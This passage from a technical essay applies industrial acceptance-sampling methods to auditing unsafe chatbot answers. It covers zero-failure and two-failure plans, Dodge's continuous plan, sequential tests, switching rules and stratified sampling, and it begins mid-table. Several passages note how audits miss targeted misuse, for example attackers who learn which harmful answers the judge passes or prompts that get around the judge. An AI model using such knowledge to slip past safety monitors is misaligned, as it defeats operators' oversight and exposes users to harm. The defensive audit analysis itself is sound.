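| 0.01% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.05% | 61% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 65% |
| 0.2% | 14% | 21% |
| 0.3% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The zero-failure curve drops steeply from the start, so even excellent systems often fail. The curve for the plan with the allowance stays almost flat near the top, bends at around 0.05% and then falls more sharply. The curves cross at 0.3%, beyond which the plan with the allowance is stricter.

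*Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2021) finds that one interpretation of European rules on measuring instruments permits a zero-failure plan that rejects more than a third of lots at the acceptable level of 1% defective. The paper's own plan checks 82 items, allows two defects and has a producer's risk of 2.8%. The US Department of Defense's 1996 standard MIL-STD-1916 allows no defects in any sample, on the grounds that companies committed to continuous improvement would not want to plan for them. An allowance of two unsafe answers only affects whether the lot passes, so a safety team that shares this reluctance can still investigate both answers and fix the cause.

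Under any sampling plan, an operator who fails an audit should not simply draw another sample, because each retry gives an unsafe lot another chance to pass, just as redrawing does for an unsafe draft. A lot in which 0.3% of answers are unsafe has a 5% chance of passing one 998-answer audit, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

### Auditors who make mistakes

An auditor who misses 20% of unsafe answers sees a failure rate of 0.24% when the true rate is 0.3%. Putting 0.24% into the formula raises the required sample from 998 to 1,247 answers, a fairly modest increase.

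False alarms do much more damage. If the auditor wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a sample of 1,247 will contain about 12 false flags, and a zero-failure plan would pass a flawless lot less than once in 250,000 audits. In *Investigating design of zero acceptance number single sampling plans with inspection errors*, Chattinnawat (2013) also finds that error rates of 1% sharply reduce the chance that a zero-failure plan accepts a lot.

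Chattinnawat adds that the usual shortcut of putting the apparent defect rate into the binomial formula overstates the chance of acceptance, especially when defects are rare. This happens because the formula ignores the size of the lot. For a lot of 2,000 answers with six unsafe ones, the formula gives a 5% chance that the lot passes a perfectly accurate audit of 998 answers, but the exact figure is 1.6%. The difference is negligible for a service with 100,000 answers a day.

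One remedy is to raise the number of flags allowed. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method by Cameron and Baldock that finds both the sample size and the cutoff for a test with both kinds of error. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* uses a similar approach to check whether a region is free of tapeworm. In a survey of 500 people with a target of 1%, it allows up to 14 positive tests, because many of them are expected to be false. The paper warns that if the false alarm rate is lower than assumed, the cutoff will be too generous and an infected region could pass.

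This works badly for a safety audit, where harm is much rarer than false alarms. With the same auditor, a system with a true failure rate of 0.05% has an apparent rate of 1.04%, and one with a true rate of 0.3% has an apparent rate of 1.24%. To tell them apart as reliably as the two-failure plan does, reviewers would have to read about 26,000 answers. They would also need to know the false alarm rate very precisely, because an increase from 1% to 1.2% would give the better system the same apparent failure rate as the worse one.

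Rereading the dozen flagged answers takes far less work. Suppose a flag counts only if a second, equally good reader agrees, and the two readers err independently. The false alarm rate falls to 0.01%, but they miss 36% of unsafe answers instead of 20%. The sample therefore has to grow to about 1,560 answers, and the plan passes 86% of flawless lots. A panel that discusses each flagged answer could probably do better on both counts.

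### Continuous sampling

A chatbot produces a stream of answers, and cutting it into days is somewhat arbitrary. Harold Dodge proposed a plan for continuous production in 1943. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes it in two steps:

1. Inspect every item until i in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a random fraction f. When one of these is bad, go back to step 1.

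The average share of items inspected is

f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i]

The plan inspects more answers when more of them are unsafe. With i = 1,000 and f = 5%, it inspects 8% of answers if 0.05% are unsafe, 52% if 0.3% are, and 96% if 0.62% are. If the operator replaces every unsafe answer it finds, no more than about 0.15% of released answers are unsafe on average, whatever the rate before inspection.

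Replacing an answer requires checking it before release. People can't do this for a busy chatbot, so the inspector would have to be a slower, more accurate set of judges, and anything those judges miss would add to the 0.15%. If the judges wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, the plan would need more than two million answers on average to find 1,000 in a row without a flag.

The 0.15% limit also assumes a constant failure rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but a different one:

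(1/f − 1) / (1/f + i)

For the same settings this is 1.9%, about 12 times as high. According to Hryniewicz, White showed in 1965 that it describes the output of a process controlled by an omniscient "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector. Critics consider those conditions hardly realistic in a factory. They are more realistic for a chatbot with hostile users, although such users normally can't see which step the inspection is in.

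Hryniewicz's main complaint about the original plan is that a single bad item triggers full inspection. At a failure rate of 0.05% and 100,000 answers a day, this would happen more than twice a day. In a 1951 variant, Dodge and Torrey return to full inspection only if a second bad item turns up soon after the first, and another variant also checks the next four items after each bad one. Belyaev's 1975 plan is stricter, because each bad item found during full inspection adds another i to the number of good ones still needed to end it. With i = 1,000, a pipeline whose failure rate stays above 0.1% eventually enters full inspection and never leaves it. That seems a sensible rule for a safety layer if the operator can afford the inspection.

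### Sequential tests and running totals

With a sequential test, an auditor decides after each answer whether to pass the system, fail it or keep reading. The classic version, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, compares how likely the results so far would be under two failure rates. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a sequential test to check, query by query, whether simulated model providers report their token counts honestly.

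With one set of limits for unsafe-answer rates of 0.05% and 0.3%, the system passes after about 1,155 safe answers with no unsafe ones. Each unsafe answer adds about 715 to the number of safe answers needed. The system fails if a second unsafe answer appears within about the first 530 answers, a third within 1,250, a fourth within 1,960, and so on. The producer's and consumer's risks are both a little over 5%. The test takes an average of about 1,600 answers at a rate of 0.05% and about 900 at 0.3%, compared with 2,100 for the fixed plan, which has a higher producer's risk. Reviewers may look at the results as often as they like, because the limits account for repeated checks.

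A related plan by Beattie (1962), which Hryniewicz also describes, is for monitoring a service indefinitely. The inspector takes regular samples and keeps a running total. After each sample, the inspector adds the number of bad items minus a fixed allowance, setting the total to zero if it would go negative. When the total reaches a limit, inspection moves to a reject zone.

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 answers a day, subtract an allowance of 1.5 from each day's count of unsafe answers, and raise an alarm when the running total reaches 3. Days with two, three, one and three unsafe answers bring the total to 0.5, 2, 1.5 and 3, which raises an alarm on the fourth day. If the true rate of unsafe answers is 0.05%, false alarms occur about once every four years, whereas the daily zero-failure audit would fail more than once every three days. If the rate is 0.3%, the alarm comes after an average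 of 2.7 days.

### Normal and tightened inspection

Switching rules let an operator treat a system with a good record more leniently. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a quick switching scheme that Romboski published in 1969. It uses two plans with the same sample size, a normal one and a tightened one with a smaller allowance. A rejected lot switches inspection to the tightened plan, and an accepted lot switches it back. If the normal plan accepts a lot with probability P_N and the tightened plan with probability P_T, the long-run acceptance rate is

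P_T / (1 − P_N + P_T)

For example, reviewers could read 1,600 answers a day and allow two unsafe ones under normal inspection but only one under tightened inspection. This scheme passes 94.5% of lots when 0.05% of answers are unsafe, and 5.3% when 0.3% are. It has a lower producer's risk than the fixed two-failure plan, and reviewers read about three-quarters as many answers. Military and civilian standards use slower switching rules for the same purpose. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the normal plan inspects 50 items and the tightened plan inspects 80, and both allow one defect. A single plan with the same operating characteristic curve would need to inspect 233 items.

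The savings depend on past lots being informative about the next one. On the first day after a sudden change to 0.3%, the normal plan still passes the lot 14% of the time. *Attribute Sampling Plans* also warns that producer and customer lose the benefits if they ignore the switching rules, and a company would be tempted to ignore them during a product launch.

### After a change of model, judge or traffic

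Suppose a service that gives 100,000 answers a day installs a new generator, and the failure rate jumps from 0.05% to 0.3%. The rules lead to very different responses.

| Rule | Answers checked per day before the change | Reaction at 0.3% | False alarms at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure audit | 998 | 95% chance of failing on the first day | 39% of days |
| Two-failure audit | 2,100 | 95% chance of failing on the first day | 9% of days |
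| Quick switching | 1,600 | 86% chance of failing on the first day, then 95% after each failure | 5.5% of days |
| Running total | 1,000 | alarm after 2.7 days on average | once in four years |
| Dodge's plan | about 8,000 | full inspection after about 6,700 answers, or 1.6 hours | 2.4 times a day |

Dodge's plan is by far the fastest. While it is checking 5% of answers, an average of 19 unsafe ones get past before it catches one, however large the jump. The running total would let through about 800 before raising an alarm. But Dodge's plan needs eight times as much checking, so it only makes sense with an automated inspector.

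Because the operator knows when a planned change will happen, it could first give the new model to a small share of users, run the sequential test on those answers, and release the model to everyone only if it passes. After the full release, the daily audits should start with tightened inspection, under which a lot at 0.3% passes only 4.8% of the time. The operator should do the same for a new judge or threshold.

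Traffic can change without notice, for instance when a prompt that gets around the judge spreads online. The operator won't know when to start a new lot, so needs a rule that runs continuously. The running total is suited to detecting slow drift that no single day's audit would catch. When it raises an alarm, the operator should first compare the mix of prompts with the previous month's, since reverting the model won't help if the users have changed.

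### The chance that a passed lot is bad

The consumer's risk is the chance that a bad lot passes. After an audit, the operator wants to know the chance that a lot that passed is bad, which also depends on how common bad lots are. A judge's miss rate differs from the released failure rate in the same way.

Uhlig, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability*, give an example in which a plan accepts 95% of good lots and 25% of bad ones. If 20% of lots are bad, only 6.2% of accepted lots are bad. If 4% are bad, only 1.1% of accepted lots are bad, but 61.5% of rejected lots are good. They also rework an example from Brush (1986), in which three-quarters of lots are good, with 0.1% of items defective, and the rest are bad, with 0.3% defective. The plan tests 125 items from each lot and accepts the lot only if none fail. Under this plan, 21% of accepted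 lots are bad and 53% of rejected lots are good. Brush called such results shocking, but Uhlig and colleagues point out that the plan rejects only 17% of lots.

The same calculation works for the audit plans. Suppose 10% of days are bad, with a failure rate of 0.3%, and the rest are good, with a rate of 0.05%. With the 998-answer plan, fewer than 1% of the days that pass are bad, but 79% of the days that fail are good. With the two-failure plan, 46% of the days that fail are good. Reviewers will probably start to ignore alarms if four out of five are false, and this is a better argument for allowing two failures than fairness to the operator.

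Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, argue that each kind of risk has its own use. The classical risks help to design a plan but are useless after inspection, because they depend on the lot's true quality, which nobody knows. The paper also describes a standard plan for lots of 1,200, with a quality limit of 6.5% defective, that inspects 80 items and allows up to ten defective items. A lot with exactly ten in its sample, or 12.5%, passes even though it almost certainly exceeds the limit.

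The two-failure plan has a similar weakness. If an operator starts with no opinion about the failure rate and finds two unsafe answers in 2,100, there is only a 5% chance that the true rate is above 0.3%, but a 91% chance that it is above 0.05%. Passing the audit therefore doesn't justify claiming that the system meets a 0.05% target.

Even a clean sample can leave considerable doubt about a small lot. *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive* (Bernburg and Klauenberg, 2025) examines an international standard that limits the classical consumer's risk to about 10%. For a lot of 90, the standard calls for a sample of 50 with no defects. If every possible number of defects was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one defect among the other 40 items after such a sample is 44%. That starting assumption is very pessimistic for most products, but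 the result might still be a fair warning about a new and rarely used type of prompt.

Earlier evidence can also reduce the number of answers an operator has to read. Uhlig and colleagues design a plan for a limit of 10% defective, starting from a belief that the rate averages 10% and is more likely to be low than high. To be 95% sure that a lot meets the limit, they need 20 items with no defects instead of the 29 given by the zero-failure formula, because their starting belief counts as nine good items. An operator could use past audits in the same way. If each of yesterday's 998 safe answers counts as half an answer, 499 more safe answers are enough today.

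That discount should be much larger after a change of model, because the older answers came from a different system. ISO's *Sampling-based conformity assessment*, a draft technical report, includes a method that gives older data less weight. The report explicitly covers AI classification systems, where a defective unit is a wrong classification. It leaves inspection error to later work, so its plans are not directly applicable to audits with unreliable reviewers.

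### Sampling for rare harm

At a failure rate of 0.05%, a random sample of 1,000 answers will usually contain one unsafe answer or none. Reading more of the doubtful answers and weighting the results, as in estimating a judge's miss rate, makes better use of the reviewers' time. In this method, called stratified sampling, the operator groups released answers by the judge's score. If group h makes up a share W_h of answers, has an unsafe rate p_h and gets n_h reviews, the variance of the overall estimate is

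Σ W_h² · p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

To minimize the variance of the estimated unsafe rate, the number of reviews in each group should be proportional to W_h √[p_h(1 − p_h)], where W_h is the group's share of released answers and p_h is the fraction of its answers that are unsafe. Suppose the judge was doubtful about 2% of released answers, of which 2% are unsafe, and confident about the rest, of which 0.01% are unsafe. Of 1,000 reviews, about 222 should go to the doubtful group, 11 times its share of the traffic. The variance is then less than a third of that of a simple random sample of the same size.

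*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this method for audits of online platforms. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people label the sampled items. Manickavasagam (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describes a similar system that has run daily in production for over a year. It samples from what users viewed, is more likely to pick items that are widely seen or look risky, and corrects for this in the estimate. A language model labels the sample, and the operators check its labels against a reference set. Labeling errors can bias the estimate, unlike errors in the classifier used only to choose the sample.

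Error rates estimated from small groups are very rough. In *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026), a stratified audit of 610 accepted outputs gave a weighted estimate that 18.5% were wrongly accepted. For four commercial models with only 12 to 15 usable items each, the rates ranged from 8% to 23%, and the paper treats them as qualitative only.

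The largest savings come from leaving out a whole group. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) tests how small changes to the input affect a model's predictions. Its audits skipped a subset certified to contain no failures and needed 82% to 97% fewer queries for the same accuracy. A high safety score does not certify that a group contains no failures. In the example, each unsafe answer that reviewers find in the confident group represents about 126 in a day's 100,000, enough to more than triple the estimated failure rate.

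Score-weighted sampling is also worse than random sampling at ruling out harm. If reviewers find nothing unsafe in the 1,000 answers, a random sample rules out failure rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence. The weighted sample rules out only rates above 0.38%, because all the unsafe answers could be in the confident group, which got fewer reviews. An operator who wants a pass or fail decision should use a random sample, and keep the weighted one for estimating the rate and finding examples to fix.

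Neither kind of sample is likely to reveal targeted misuse. Suppose one user gets 20 harmful answers out of the day's 100,000. The failure rate is 0.02%, and a random sample of 998 has an 82% chance of containing none of the 20. Even if reviewers found one, the day's failure rate would still be well below a target of 0.05%. Weighting by score may make detection less likely, since an attacker who has learned which harmful answers the judge misses gets answers that were scored as safe.

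Sampling accounts instead of answers would help somewhat, because harmful answers cluster by account. If 100 of 100,000 accounts are hostile, a random sample of 998 accounts has a 63% chance of including at least one, though reviewers would have to read each account's whole history. The operator can also treat attack attempts by hired testers as a separate lot. If 998 independent attempts produced no harmful answers, the operator could be 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than about 0.3% of the time, but would learn nothing about methods the testers hadn't thought of.
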